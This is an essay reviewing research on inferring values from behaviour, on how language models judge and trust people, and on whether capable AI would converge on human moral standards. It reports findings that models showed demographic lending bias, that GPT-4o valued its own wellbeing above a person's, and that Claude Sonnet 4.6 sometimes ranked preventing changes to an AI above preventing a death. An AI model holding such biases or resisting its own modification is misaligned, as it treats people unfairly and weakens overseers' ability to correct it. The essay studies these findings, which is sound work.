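A system doesn't always need to find the one true reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward *partially identifiable* if even unlimited data would leave several candidates. The ambiguity is harmless if all the candidates give the same result for the task at hand. For example, whether the manager's behaviour comes from taste, prejudice or mistake doesn't matter if the hospital only wants to predict whom the manager would hire under the same conditions, but it matters a lot if the hospital wants to hire better than the manager does.

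Suppose a nurse can take a bonus worth 6 points now or enrol in a two-year course, and values next year's rewards at 90% of this year's. Here are two possible accounts of what the course is worth to the nurse:

| | This year | Next year | Total at 90% | Total at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only finishing matters | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Each year has its own rewards | 4.5 | 5 | 9 | 7 |

Both accounts predict equally strongly that the nurse will choose the course, so we can't tell from this choice which is correct. If we only want to advise this nurse about the course, we don't need to know. But suppose we use the same rewards to advise someone who values next year's rewards half as much as this year's. If only finishing matters, that person should take the bonus, which is worth 6 to them while the course is worth 5, but if each year has its own rewards, they should take the course.

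The two accounts differ by *potential shaping*, which assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each situation s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the example, γ, the value of next year's rewards relative to this year's, is 0.9, and Φ is 5 for being halfway through the course and 0 otherwise. The additions cancel over time except for a constant that depends on the starting point, so the best plan stays the same. If γ changes but the additions don't, they no longer cancel.

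Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this problem is very general. If people choose better options more often, in the way the usual formulas assume, little ambiguity remains as long as the system uses the learned reward in the same environment. But the learned reward isn't guaranteed to lead to good decisions if the environment or the value of future rewards changes even slightly, or if the system is slightly wrong about how much people discount the future. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that typical errors are large. Skalse and Abate still recommend caution, because no model of human behaviour will be completely accurate.

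Random slips can make values easier to infer. If a manager always picks the better of two applicants, we can infer only how the manager ranks them. If the manager picks the better one 60% of the time when the applicants are close and 99% when they are far apart, we can also infer the size of the difference, but only if we know how slips depend on it. Skalse and colleagues also showed that combining sources can reduce ambiguity if each source rules out rewards that the other allows. They found that most sources leave similar ambiguities when they come from a single environment, so the hospital might learn more from managers' decisions in several hospitals than from another kind of data about one.

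All these results start from an assumption about how people turn values into choices, which Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't infer from behaviour. The hospital can use the results to help work out how much it will learn after it has decided what counts as a mistake, but it can't use them to make that decision.

### What people would want on reflection

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should be guided by what he called humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these wishes agreed.

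This would give the hospital a way to interpret the manager's decisions. If the manager would start hiring quiet applicants after learning how well they perform, the old habit was a mistake. If the manager feels uneasy around quiet people and wishes not to, the AI should disregard that unease. If the manager would still prefer bold applicants with the mistake corrected and the unease gone, boldness is part of what the manager values.

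The AI would still need to know which changes count as improvements. Learning accurate performance figures presumably counts, unlike being worn down by a persuasive colleague. Yudkowsky wanted people's own wishes to guide the extrapolation too, which would leave the programmers less to decide. But the AI would need some initial way of interpreting those wishes, which raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

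The proposal also relies on people's values converging as they reflect. Better knowledge would remove many disagreements about values, because they depend on disagreements about facts, but two fully informed managers might still disagree about whether a livelier ward is worth slightly slower work. Arguments led some participants in Slovic and Tversky's study to change their answers, but this doesn't show that everyone would come to hold the same values. The outcome might depend on which argument someone heard first. Nobody has carried out an extrapolation like the one Yudkowsky described, so we don't know how much of human morality would converge.

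Where people's values don't converge, it may be sensible for an AI considering a drastic change to the world to hold back. Holding back is harder for an evaluator. A hospital with one vacancy and two applicants has to choose one of them, even if its managers would never agree about which is better.

Even an AI that correctly extrapolated our values might not use the metrics we use now. If managers would stop caring about boldness after enough reflection, such an AI would rank applicants differently from the way the managers currently do, because matching their current rankings would mean copying their mistakes.

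## How far language models agree when they judge people, and why

Nobody has settled which of a manager's choices are mistakes or what people would want on reflection, but language models already judge people, so we can compare their judgements with ours and with each other's. Explaining any agreement is harder, because today's models have so much in common.

### Managers, borrowers and babysitters

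*A closer look at how large language models trust humans*, by Valeria Lerman and Yaniv Dover, compares five models with about 1,000 people. It uses a theory that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed in 1995. They defined trust as a willingness to rely on someone whether or not we can monitor or control them, and argued that it depends on how we judge that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence at whatever we need from them. Benevolence is wanting to do us good, and not only for selfish reasons, which overlaps with the caring part of empathy. Integrity is sticking to principles we share, which covers much of what people mean by consistency.

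Lerman and Dover described a person as high or low in each of the three traits. They also varied the person's gender, age (20, 40 or 60) and religion (Christian, Jewish or Muslim), which made 144 descriptions. The five scenarios were trusting a senior manager, lending to a friend who is starting a business, donating to a friend's nonprofit, choosing how many days to travel with a trip instructor, and choosing how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter. Each model judged every description 12 times in every scenario, for a total of 43,200 runs across all models. Each human participant judged one description in one scenario.

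The models' ratings changed more with the described traits than people's ratings did. In the manager scenario, the models rated the manager's competence 3.58 points higher on average when the description portrayed the manager as competent. The differences were 3.29 points for benevolence and 3.22 for integrity, and the models' averages ran from about 1 to about 5, almost the whole range. Human ratings moved in the same direction, but only by 1.57, 1.49 and 1.28 points. Lerman and Dover used these ratings to check whether readers noticed the traits, and measured trust separately. The table gives the correlations between trust in the manager and the three ratings.

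| | Competence | Benevolence | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five models | 0.44 to 0.64 | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.62 to 0.75 |
| People | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Models and people both prefer an honest manager to a dishonest one, as expected, but some models also matched people in a less obvious way in the loan scenario. With the other traits held constant, three of the five models recommended smaller loans to borrowers they rated as more benevolent, by about $500 to $5,600 per rating point. People did the same, by about $7,500 per point. Perhaps these models and people both treated a friend's soft-heartedness as a sign of poor business sense. The human figure is uncertain because people's ratings of benevolence and integrity were so highly correlated (0.87) that it is hard to separate their effects.

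The models were also more predictable than people. The three traits and the demographic details explained between 56% and 84% of the variation in how long each model would leave a child with the babysitter, but only 21% for people. For donations, they explained 6% to 26% for the models and almost nothing for people. Part of this difference comes from the study's design, as Lerman and Dover acknowledge. The human answers came from 200 individuals in each scenario, with different budgets and different ideas about babysitters. Each set of model answers came from a single model answering 1,728 times, and one person who answered that often might also look predictable.

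The experiment doesn't test whether models would arrive at these three categories on their own, because the researchers wrote the traits into the descriptions and then asked about them in a questionnaire. A model that read a nurse's shift logs and messages might have used different categories. The questionnaire also came in the same conversation as the decision, so the model's answers may be more consistent than they otherwise would be. The study didn't use the same Gemini models in every scenario, and developers have since released newer models, including successors to GPT-5, the most recent OpenAI model in the study.

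### The halo effect

A good impression of one quality often raises our opinion of a person's other qualities, an error psychologists call the *halo effect*. In the manager scenario, the correlation between ratings of benevolence and integrity was 0.72 for people and between 0.13 and 0.57 for the models. The correlation between ratings of competence and integrity was 0.54 for people and between 0.00 and 0.35 for the models.

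The researchers combined high and low levels of the traits in every possible way, so a kind manager was no more likely to be honest than an unkind one. Ratings that followed the descriptions exactly would therefore have shown correlations near zero between traits, and the models' correlations were closer to zero than people's.

Describing a manager as kind probably made people think the manager was more honest. Some of the human correlation could come from generous participants who gave their manager high marks for everything, but this probably doesn't explain all of it. A rough calculation from the averages and test statistics in the paper suggests that generosity alone could have produced a correlation of at most about 0.65 between benevolence and integrity, and only if it affected both ratings identically.

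The strength of the halo effect varied by model and by scenario. In the manager scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of the three traits were almost unrelated, while GPT-4o mini's ratings looked more like a person's. When the models judged babysitters, their ratings of benevolence and integrity had correlations of 0.53 to 0.68, compared with 0.86 for people.

If a model had a weaker halo effect than people do, it would rank people differently even if it used the same categories. Suppose a hospital's managers read complaints about a brilliant surgeon but assume he is kind to the nurses because they admire his skill. A model that reads the same complaints and keeps competence separate from kindness may give him a much lower score as a colleague. In this case the model's judgment would be better. But we can't conclude that the model has discovered how these traits are really related. Lerman and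 Dover point out that the models' ratings resemble the textbook theory of trust, which may well have been in their training data.

### Age, gender and religion

All five models recommended lending about $1,900 to $7,700 more to a man than to a woman with the same description. They also recommended lending about $10,800 to $34,700 more to a 60-year-old than to a 20-year-old. Four of the five clearly recommended lending more to a Jewish borrower than to a Christian one, by about $1,700 to $13,900.

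Lerman and Dover conclude that the models had stronger demographic biases than people. Their evidence of bias in the models is good, but their comparison with people is weak. The human participants lent women about $4,300 more than men and 60-year-olds about $4,200 less than 20-year-olds, and neither difference was statistically significant. With only 201 participants, these estimates are too rough to show that people were less biased.

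In the manager scenario, the same demographic details barely affected the judgements of either models or people. A hospital that tested a model only on judgements of managers could therefore conclude that it treats men and women alike, even though it might treat them differently when awarding training grants.

### Fitting a scale of values

If models judge people alike, it may be because they value the same things. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for shared values by asking 18 open and 5 proprietary models to choose between two outcomes at a time. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

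They then fitted an *elicited utility* to each model, a numerical scale of value that best accounts for its choices. Every outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x is 1 point above y and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When a single scale predicts choices that the researchers did not use to fit it, the choices are consistent with one another. More capable models had more consistent choices, and the largest ones preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of the cases tested.

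The scales of more capable models were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data made the models resemble each other, but they did not test this. Part of the trend may arise because weaker models answered less consistently, which would make their scales look less alike even if their underlying values were the same as those of stronger models. If two models had identical preferences but chance accounted for half of the variation in each one's fitted utilities, their scales would correlate at only 0.5. If chance accounted for 5%, they would correlate at 0.95.

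Some of the values were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives, though it may deny valuing some countries' people over others when asked directly. The researchers estimated this ratio by fitting a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the utility of N lives in each country, then calculating how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

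These *exchange rates* magnify small differences in utility. If a is 1 for both countries and one Japanese life has a utility 2.3 points higher than one American life, the rate is e^2.3, or about 10. A gap of 1.4 points would give a rate of about 4, so a ratio of ten to one is less precise than it sounds. Most of the 500 outcomes concern states of the world, so two models with similar utilities could still disagree about which of two nurses is the better colleague.

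### The same model in a different task

Mazeika and colleagues found that their results held up when they rephrased or translated the questions. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, instead varied the task, asking five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4, could reason before choosing.

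The broad order of the 50 outcomes in this experiment barely changed between tasks. On average, a model's rankings in two different tasks correlated at 0.96. Saving a life stayed above receiving money, and receiving money stayed above owing it. But about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the tasks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two regions when writing a video script, and in none in the other tasks.

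Exchange rates shifted even more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the smallest. Between two tasks, rates typically differed by a factor of 1.55. Trhlik and colleagues calculated each rate by dividing one outcome's utility by the other's, with "no change" set to zero. This ratio doesn't measure how many lives a model would trade, and it can become huge when a utility is close to zero. The median is less sensitive to these extremes, so it is still good evidence that a single exchange rate doesn't describe a model's values in general.

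Another part of the study came closer to judging people by having the models compare 15 countries on questions such as which has cooler or more beautiful people. Changing the task produced a significant shift in 37% of the comparisons between tasks. The rate was also 37% for Llama-3.3-70B, but rewording the question produced a significant shift in only 10% of that model's tests, and changing the randomness of its answers in 5%.

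A hospital could get different rankings in the same way if it used one model to write both staff appraisals and a cheerful newsletter. The model would probably rank a kind nurse above a cruel one in both, but whether it ranked a kind nurse above an efficient one might depend on which document it was writing.

In some tasks, all five models' rankings shifted in the same direction. For example, the models ranked poorer countries higher when writing video scripts than they did on average. So models' judgements can change with the task and still agree with each other when the models are all doing the same task. The models may have learned similar conventions for each kind of writing. The study doesn't establish whether a task changes what a model values or only its guess about what the reader wants.

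### One shared core?

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people about religion, politics, money and society. Each model answered 242 of the survey's questions in 625 situations. The researchers converted the models' and people's answers into scores on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, power, achievement, tradition and stimulation (a liking for novelty and excitement).

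They conclude that advanced models share a narrow, idealised core of values at the edge of the human range. But their own table of distances between 22 models and the average person doesn't fit this well. Doubao 1.5 is 0.536 from the average person and Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 away, so the two models must be at least 0.969 apart. That is nearly twice the average distance between people (0.527), and too far for both models to belong to one narrow core.

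The table also lists which of five human types each model most resembles. Nine of the 12 closed models are closest to the rarest type, whose members score high on stimulation, power and self-direction and make up 10.5% of respondents. Six of those nine come from OpenAI, so they are far from independent. The other three closed models, Doubao, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, are closest to a different type, although Claude Sonnet 4.6, also made by Anthropic, is one of the nine. Only one of the ten open models is closest to the rarest type, and two are closer to the average person than people typically are to one another.

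Zhang and colleagues found that many models' answers varied less than those of any national population. This comparison is unfair because a country's variation comes from thousands of people, while a model's comes from asking the same system in many situations. It would be fairer to compare each model with one person who was asked the questions 625 times.

Only one of the 12 closed models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has benevolence among its three strongest values, while 11 have stimulation among theirs. If these scores are accurate, the models have stimulation in common more than kindness. But they may not be accurate, because the survey's questions were written for humans, and we may learn little from a model's answers about how it would judge a nurse.

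Zhang and colleagues give several explanations for the pattern. They first call it a direct result of alignment practices, meaning the training that makes models safe and controllable. Later they say it probably reflects both pretraining text and human feedback, and they also attribute it to models having to compress more text than they can memorise. Their comparison of models before and after instruction tuning supports a role for post-training, which moved the average scores and narrowed the range of answers. But it moved Qwen models towards the human average and early Llama models in a quite different direction, so post-training can't by itself explain why the models would converge.

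### Shared mistakes

Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes suggest a common source more strongly than shared correct answers, which may match because both models know the material. On a leaderboard with 349 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. The rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and 8 points higher for models with the same basic architecture.

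On another leaderboard, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got about 22% of the questions wrong, and they chose the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those questions. It is hard to believe that two separately developed models would match so closely, though the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were directly related.

Most pairs are less clear-cut, because a wrong answer can be tempting to everyone. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and people who get it wrong choose them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two independent people who are both wrong will agree 54% of the time, compared with a third of the time if each wrong option were equally popular. This could also help explain why more accurate models share more mistakes. They get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors may be mostly on questions with an especially tempting wrong answer.

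For the résumé ratings, coming from the same company raised the correlation between two models' departures from the human labels by only 0.02, which was not statistically significant. More accurate models departed from the labels in more similar ways. The small company effect counts against each company's own post-training being the main source of agreement. The source seems to be something that models from different companies share, which could be training data from the web, a common teacher model, or sensitivity to qualities in the résumés that the labellers overlooked.

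The loan recommendations can also reveal shared mistakes, even without known correct answers. All five models recommended lending more to men, while the human participants did not. The researchers varied gender separately from the traits, so nothing else in the descriptions justified the difference. The models seem more likely to have picked up this preference from a common source than to have learned something about the borrowers. Age is harder to interpret because older people may have more business experience, which a model could reasonably consider.

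Shared mistakes matter even if we never find their source. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If 20 employers ranked people at random and independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model instead, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, since accurate evaluators would reject many of the same people. But when one employer's model wrongly rejects someone, the next employer's model may repeat the mistake.

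### Text, training and copying

There are several possible causes of the agreement between models, and the evidence for some is better than for others.

Mazeika and colleagues favour pretraining text as the explanation for this agreement. Trhlik and colleagues suspect it too, because they found similar effects in models from American, French and Chinese developers. But shared post-training methods could also produce that pattern, and they tested only post-trained models. The experiment by Christian and colleagues on "Love" and "Freedom" is better evidence that pretraining influences values, but it showed only that differences between pretrained models persist, not that similar pretraining makes models more alike.

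The evidence on post-training is more direct. Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *Preference optimisation* then trains it to favour better answers over worse ones. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that a model's values after post-training come mostly from supervised fine-tuning, and that standard preference optimisation changes them little. Preference optimisation could change a model's values when the researchers made the preferred and rejected answers express different values. They did not study pretraining, so their results don't show whether pretraining or post-training matters more.

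Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the training data. They took survey questions that the majorities of two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, answered differently. They then trained three pretrained models from different developers on eleven sets of examples, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

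All three models followed the mixture of answers in their training examples and exaggerated it. If 70% of the examples matched the Democratic answer, the model sided with Democrats on more than 70% of the questions where it agreed with either group. This remained true when the researchers looked at the probabilities of all the answers, so it was not only because a model that always gives its most likely answer turns a 70% majority into a unanimous one. The exaggeration was weaker when the models reasoned before answering. The training also shifted answers to questions that the examples had not covered, though by less.

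This suggests how developers could produce similar models without coordinating. Suppose three companies' training examples favour kindness over efficiency 60%, 70% and 80% of the time. If each model exaggerates the preference in its examples, all three may end up choosing kindness almost always. A fourth company whose examples favour kindness 40% of the time would get a model that strongly favours efficiency. Exaggeration therefore makes models more alike only if their developers' examples favour the same value.

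Copying is a third possible cause, since developers often use one model's answers to train another (*distillation*). Liu and colleagues trained teacher models to favour opposite groups, then had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary test sets, including one of mathematics problems. They then trained smaller student models on these answers. None of the questions asked for an opinion about the survey topics, but the two groups of students still came to differ in the same direction as their teachers. This happened with every test set and every student model, including students from other developers' model families.

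If two companies train their models on a third model's answers to arithmetic problems, both models might also pick up some of its values. A hospital that bought both could then mistake copying for independent agreement, even if neither company had trained its model to judge people. We don't know how much of the agreement between commercial models comes from such copying, because companies rarely disclose which models' answers they used.

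Finally, the models may agree because they have detected something true about people, such as that honest managers are safer to trust. None of these studies can test this. Their managers and babysitters were invented, so nobody could check whether the trustworthy ones kept their promises. Résumés describe candidates more realistically, but Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with human labels rather than with later job performance. Even if a judgement is correct, the models could have learned it from text, since people have been writing about whom to trust for thousands of years. The models' shared categories could also just be abstractions that different systems converge on.

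### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could separate these causes by building evaluators that differ in four ways:

- Pretraining text: modern web pages, or English from before 1931.
- Post-training examples: mostly favouring kindness over efficiency, or mostly the reverse.
- Teacher: a modern language model writes the answers to ordinary tasks such as arithmetic, or people do.
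- World: simulated hospital records in which nurses who respond to distress improve their colleagues' wellbeing, or records in which they have no effect and punctual nurses do.

Two options for each of the four factors give 16 combinations. Two models can differ by chance even after the same training, so the researchers should train each combination several times. Three copies of each would make 48 models.

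The records should describe what nurses did without naming their traits. An entry might record that a nurse stayed twenty minutes after her shift with a crying patient, but not that she was empathetic. Each evaluator would learn to predict colleagues' wellbeing from these records, then rate new nurses and explain the ratings in its own words. People who didn't know how the evaluator had been trained would decide whether its explanations described empathy, punctuality or something else. Unlike the experiment on trust, this would let the evaluators come up with their own categories.

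The results could point to different causes:

| Result | Likely source of the weight on empathy |
|---|---|
| Evaluators rely on empathy only where it improves wellbeing | The world |
| They rely on it in both worlds, but more after web pretraining | Modern text |
| They rely on it in both worlds, but more after examples that favour kindness | Post-training |
| They rely on it in both worlds, but more after learning from a modern model | Copying |
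| They rely on it equally in both worlds, whatever their training | Something all of them share, such as older human writing or their architecture |

The causes would probably combine. An evaluator might at first give weight to empathy because of the text it was trained on, then revise that weight as it processed more records. The researchers should measure how many records this revision takes. If a web-trained evaluator needed 50,000 records to stop relying on empathy in a world where it made no difference, and one trained on older text needed only 5,000, the difference would measure how strongly modern text had shaped the first evaluator's judgement. The researchers could also train a system on the records alone, with every action replaced by an arbitrary symbol. The symbols wouldn't show that staying with a crying patient is kind, so any weight the system gave to such actions would have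 to come from the records.

A simulated hospital can show whether evaluators detect a pattern that researchers built into it, but not whether the pattern exists in real hospitals. To test that, a real hospital could assign nurses to wards at random for a few months and ask their colleagues about their own wellbeing, without mentioning the nurses. If colleagues reported higher wellbeing on wards with more empathetic nurses, it would be hard to explain the difference by anyone's reputation or by what a model had read.

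Pretraining would be the most expensive part, but researchers could save much of that cost by starting with talkie and its modern twin. They would have to use the versions from before post-training, because post-training exposed talkie to a modern model's grading.

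## Whether an evaluator that knows the standards would adopt them

Researchers could use experiments like these to learn why an evaluator gives weight to empathy, but not whether it cares about empathy. Recognising empathy in people, having empathy, and preferring empathetic people are different things. An insurance investigator may see which nurses would bend the rules for a frightened patient, and feel nothing for the nurse or the patient. A nurse who shares her patients' distress may still prefer brisk colleagues because they finish on time. A manager who feels little empathy may insist on hiring empathetic nurses because he thinks patients deserve them.

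A system that predicts colleagues' wellbeing only needs to recognise empathy. Convergence on motives would also require it to prefer empathetic people, even if its designers had given it some other target. Like the manager, it might prefer them without having empathy itself.

### From knowing to caring

Several philosophers have defended views that, taken together, imply that a capable AI would come to care by itself:

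- There are truths about how we should judge people, and they don't depend on what anyone happens to want.
- A capable enough reasoner would discover these truths.
- Anyone who fully grasps them wants to act on them.
- Therefore, a capable enough AI would want to judge people as we should judge them.

Derek Parfit believed that some things matter regardless of what anyone wants. In *On What Matters* (2011), he predicted that nearly all of us would come to similar beliefs about what matters if we knew the relevant facts, considered the arguments carefully and were free of distorting influences. This prediction is hard to test, because a defender can blame any remaining disagreement on an undiscovered distortion. It also covers only beliefs, and Parfit didn't think that believing you have a reason to do something guarantees that you will want to do it.

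In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that we have a reason to do whatever we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. On this view, someone who judges that she ought to help a patient but has no inclination to help is irrational. Smith thought that fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any situation, and accepted that there would be no moral truths if they didn't. His argument applies to an AI only if the AI is fully rational in this demanding sense, which may require more than being good at prediction and planning.

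Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* traces the dispute to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Followers of Hume think we can use knowledge to get what we want, but not to show that we want the wrong things. Kantians think knowledge should change what we want, and that the desires of rational beings will eventually converge. One reader objected that Kant's basic principle is purely formal, so it doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. If so, two perfectly rational evaluators could both respect people and still look for different qualities in a nurse.

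In a related argument, Alan Gewirth claimed in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that anyone who acts needs freedom and some degree of wellbeing, so they must claim a right to both. To be consistent, they must then grant the same right to everyone else who acts. According to Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, András Kornai considers this a good starting point for research on AI morality. But needing something is different from claiming a right to it. An AI may need electricity to reach its goals without thinking anyone owes it electricity.

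Even if rational beings converge on the same standards, those standards may not favour us. The Oxford University Press essay imagines superintelligent systems that come to understand the universe better than we do, discover some cosmic purpose, and give up their earlier goals to serve it. That purpose might have nothing to do with humans. The essay also argues that a reliably friendly AI would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have goals and relationships, and so would have to be a rational agent. If Kant is right, making an AI friendly would therefore make it more likely to discover that we don't matter.

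### Evolution and the admiration of altruists

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against *realism*, the view that there are truths about value independent of all our attitudes. She starts from judgements that people make in most times and places, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we have reason to admire, praise and reward altruistic people. The second judgement is close to the standards in question here.

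We could have punished altruists instead of rewarding them. Street's explanation for why we reward them is that creatures who rewarded those who helped them tended to have more descendants. Natural selection shaped these judgements indirectly, by producing simpler tendencies, which we probably share with chimpanzees, to feel that some situations call for certain responses. These tendencies then influenced what we believe. If we had evolved more like lions, a mother might not resent a male for killing her young. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might think our own survival was good only insofar as it served the colony.

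A realist has to explain how evolution's influence on our values relates to the truths about value. If there is no relation, evolution pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and we could be right only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. Careful reflection doesn't solve the problem, because we can test our values only against our other values, and evolution influenced them all.

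The realist could instead say that evolution favoured ancestors who could recognise truths about value. Street replies that a simpler explanation works better. We pull a hand away from a hot surface because the reflex protects us, and she thinks the judgement that we should return favours works in much the same way. It helped our ancestors by making them return favours, whether or not it was true. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, but thinks the outline is well enough supported for her argument.

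If Street is right, there is no independent fact for an AI to discover about whether empathetic people deserve admiration. An AI that reflected on its values would also have to start from some of them. An AI that learned its values from human text would start with ours, including evolution's influence on them. If it learned them some other way, it might start with different values and reach different conclusions.

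Realists have several replies:

- Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the claim that our moral attitudes track moral facts, and argues that the three main objections to it fail.
- *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) discusses the common reply that Street's argument proves too much. Evolution also influenced our judgements about what we have reason to believe, and few people would accept that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes.
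- Skarsaune, in *Darwin and Moral Realism*, argues that evolution could have led us towards the truth without our ancestors ever detecting it.

Skarsaune's argument depends on whether pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it. Evolution made us enjoy food, company and our children's welfare because these things helped our ancestors reproduce, and we came to value them because we enjoy them. If pleasure is usually good, our enjoyment also makes these things good for us, so our beliefs about their value are largely correct. If it isn't, many of our beliefs about value are probably false, but Skarsaune thinks realists should accept that anyway.

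This is a good defence of realism, but it gives little support to our standards for judging people. Skarsaune lists admiration for altruists among the evolved tendencies that his account does not explain. He considers such tendencies weaker, and points out that Nietzsche rejected this one. He also allows that evolution may have led us away from the truth in such areas. An AI that accepted his argument would know that pain is bad for the patient who feels it. It would need a further argument to conclude that it should relieve the pain, or prefer nurses who do.

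Realism is also a weaker claim than the argument for convergence needs. Enoch explains in *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* that realists need only claim that some moral truths are objective. It might be objectively true that torturing patients for fun is wrong, while nothing objective settles how much a surgeon's kindness should count relative to her skill.

### Intelligence and goals

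Even if there are truths about how to judge people, and a capable AI could find them, it might not care about them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) introduced the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues as a means to something else. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve one's ends.

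The thesis fits well with Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, but Bostrom argues that it could be true even if Hume was wrong. A moral belief might produce some motivation, but stronger desires might override it. An extremely intelligent agent might also never acquire the beliefs that motivate. Or it might work so differently from us that it has nothing we would call beliefs and desires.

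Bostrom also uses Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit considers this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays. Similarly, an evaluator might be wrong not to care whether nurses are cruel, and still predict perfectly which nurses will be.

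A realist could object that this definition of intelligence leaves out the ability to discover moral truths. If such truths exist, it would be strange for a system that could discover truths about physics, medicine and human psychology to miss them. Bostrom's thesis also concerns only what is possible, so a realist could accept that a brilliant but indifferent AI could exist and still think that most capable AIs would turn out differently.

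Armstrong argues that if people could build an *oracle*, an AI that accurately predicts the consequences of any decision, they could attach it to a much simpler system with any goal they like. The simpler system would query the oracle about each option and pick the one that best serves its goal. For example, the hospital could ask the oracle how each applicant would treat patients, how long they would stay and what they would cost, then have a short program hire whoever costs least. The combined system would have access to everything the oracle knows about kindness but would ignore it. To reject this argument, a realist would have to say that nobody could build such an oracle, or that it would refuse to answer honestly when someone used it for a bad purpose.

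Armstrong also points out that an AI's designers would usually try to prevent its goals from changing. If they wanted a system that cared only about costs, and suspected that greater intelligence would make it kinder, they would look for ways to stop that, so convergence would have to happen despite their efforts. He repeats an online commenter's question about how strong a chess program would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

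These arguments make it very doubtful that intelligence guarantees good motives, but they don't show that actual AI systems will have bad or strange ones. Armstrong notes that designers will probably aim for a narrow range of goals, and may or may not achieve it. An AI could therefore share our motives because its developers gave it those motives, rather than because it arrived at them independently.

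### Where human empathy came from

Humans didn't become empathetic by discovering moral truths, so perhaps an AI could come to care without discovering them either. *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, suggests that our ancestors had to predict what others in their group would do, since some were allies and others might betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but our ancestors' brains all worked in much the same way, so they could imagine being in another person's position and see how they themselves would react.

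This process was never completely separate from their own feelings. When we see someone drop a rock on their toe, we imagine the pain and wince. On this account, empathy began as a side effect of predicting people. The website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, calls this a guess and says the real story is probably more complicated.

An AI can't take the same shortcut at the start of its training. It has no toes or pain signals, and it doesn't begin with a brain like ours, so it has to learn how people work as it would learn about anything else outside itself. It could become very good at predicting when people wince without any tendency to wince itself. The website compares this to a robot arm, which does the work of a human arm without blood or skin.

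The comparison with the robot arm is less convincing for language models, because they learn from an enormous record of what people felt and did. A language model uses much of the same machinery to predict what a kind person would write and to write its own replies. Its model of people may therefore influence its behaviour, much as our ancestors' predictions influenced their feelings. But the language model can also predict what a cruel person would write, so this connection doesn't favour kindness by itself. Post-training probably has a large effect on which kind of person the model usually resembles.

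The website also gives reasons for pessimism about minds that did evolve. Kindness towards outsiders may have depended on particular events in human history, such as the spread of a religion that taught that all souls were equal before God. Aliens with closer family ties, like those of ants, might cooperate well with each other and care nothing for us. We know of only one species that developed human-like morality, so estimates of how common kindness is elsewhere are little more than guesses.

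### Valuing people for their uses

An AI could also use our metrics because they serve its own goals. An AI that builds factories would want to know which suppliers deliver on time, even if it did not care about its reputation among agents that cooperate with it. It would care, as we do, about one kind of consistency without valuing anyone who had it.

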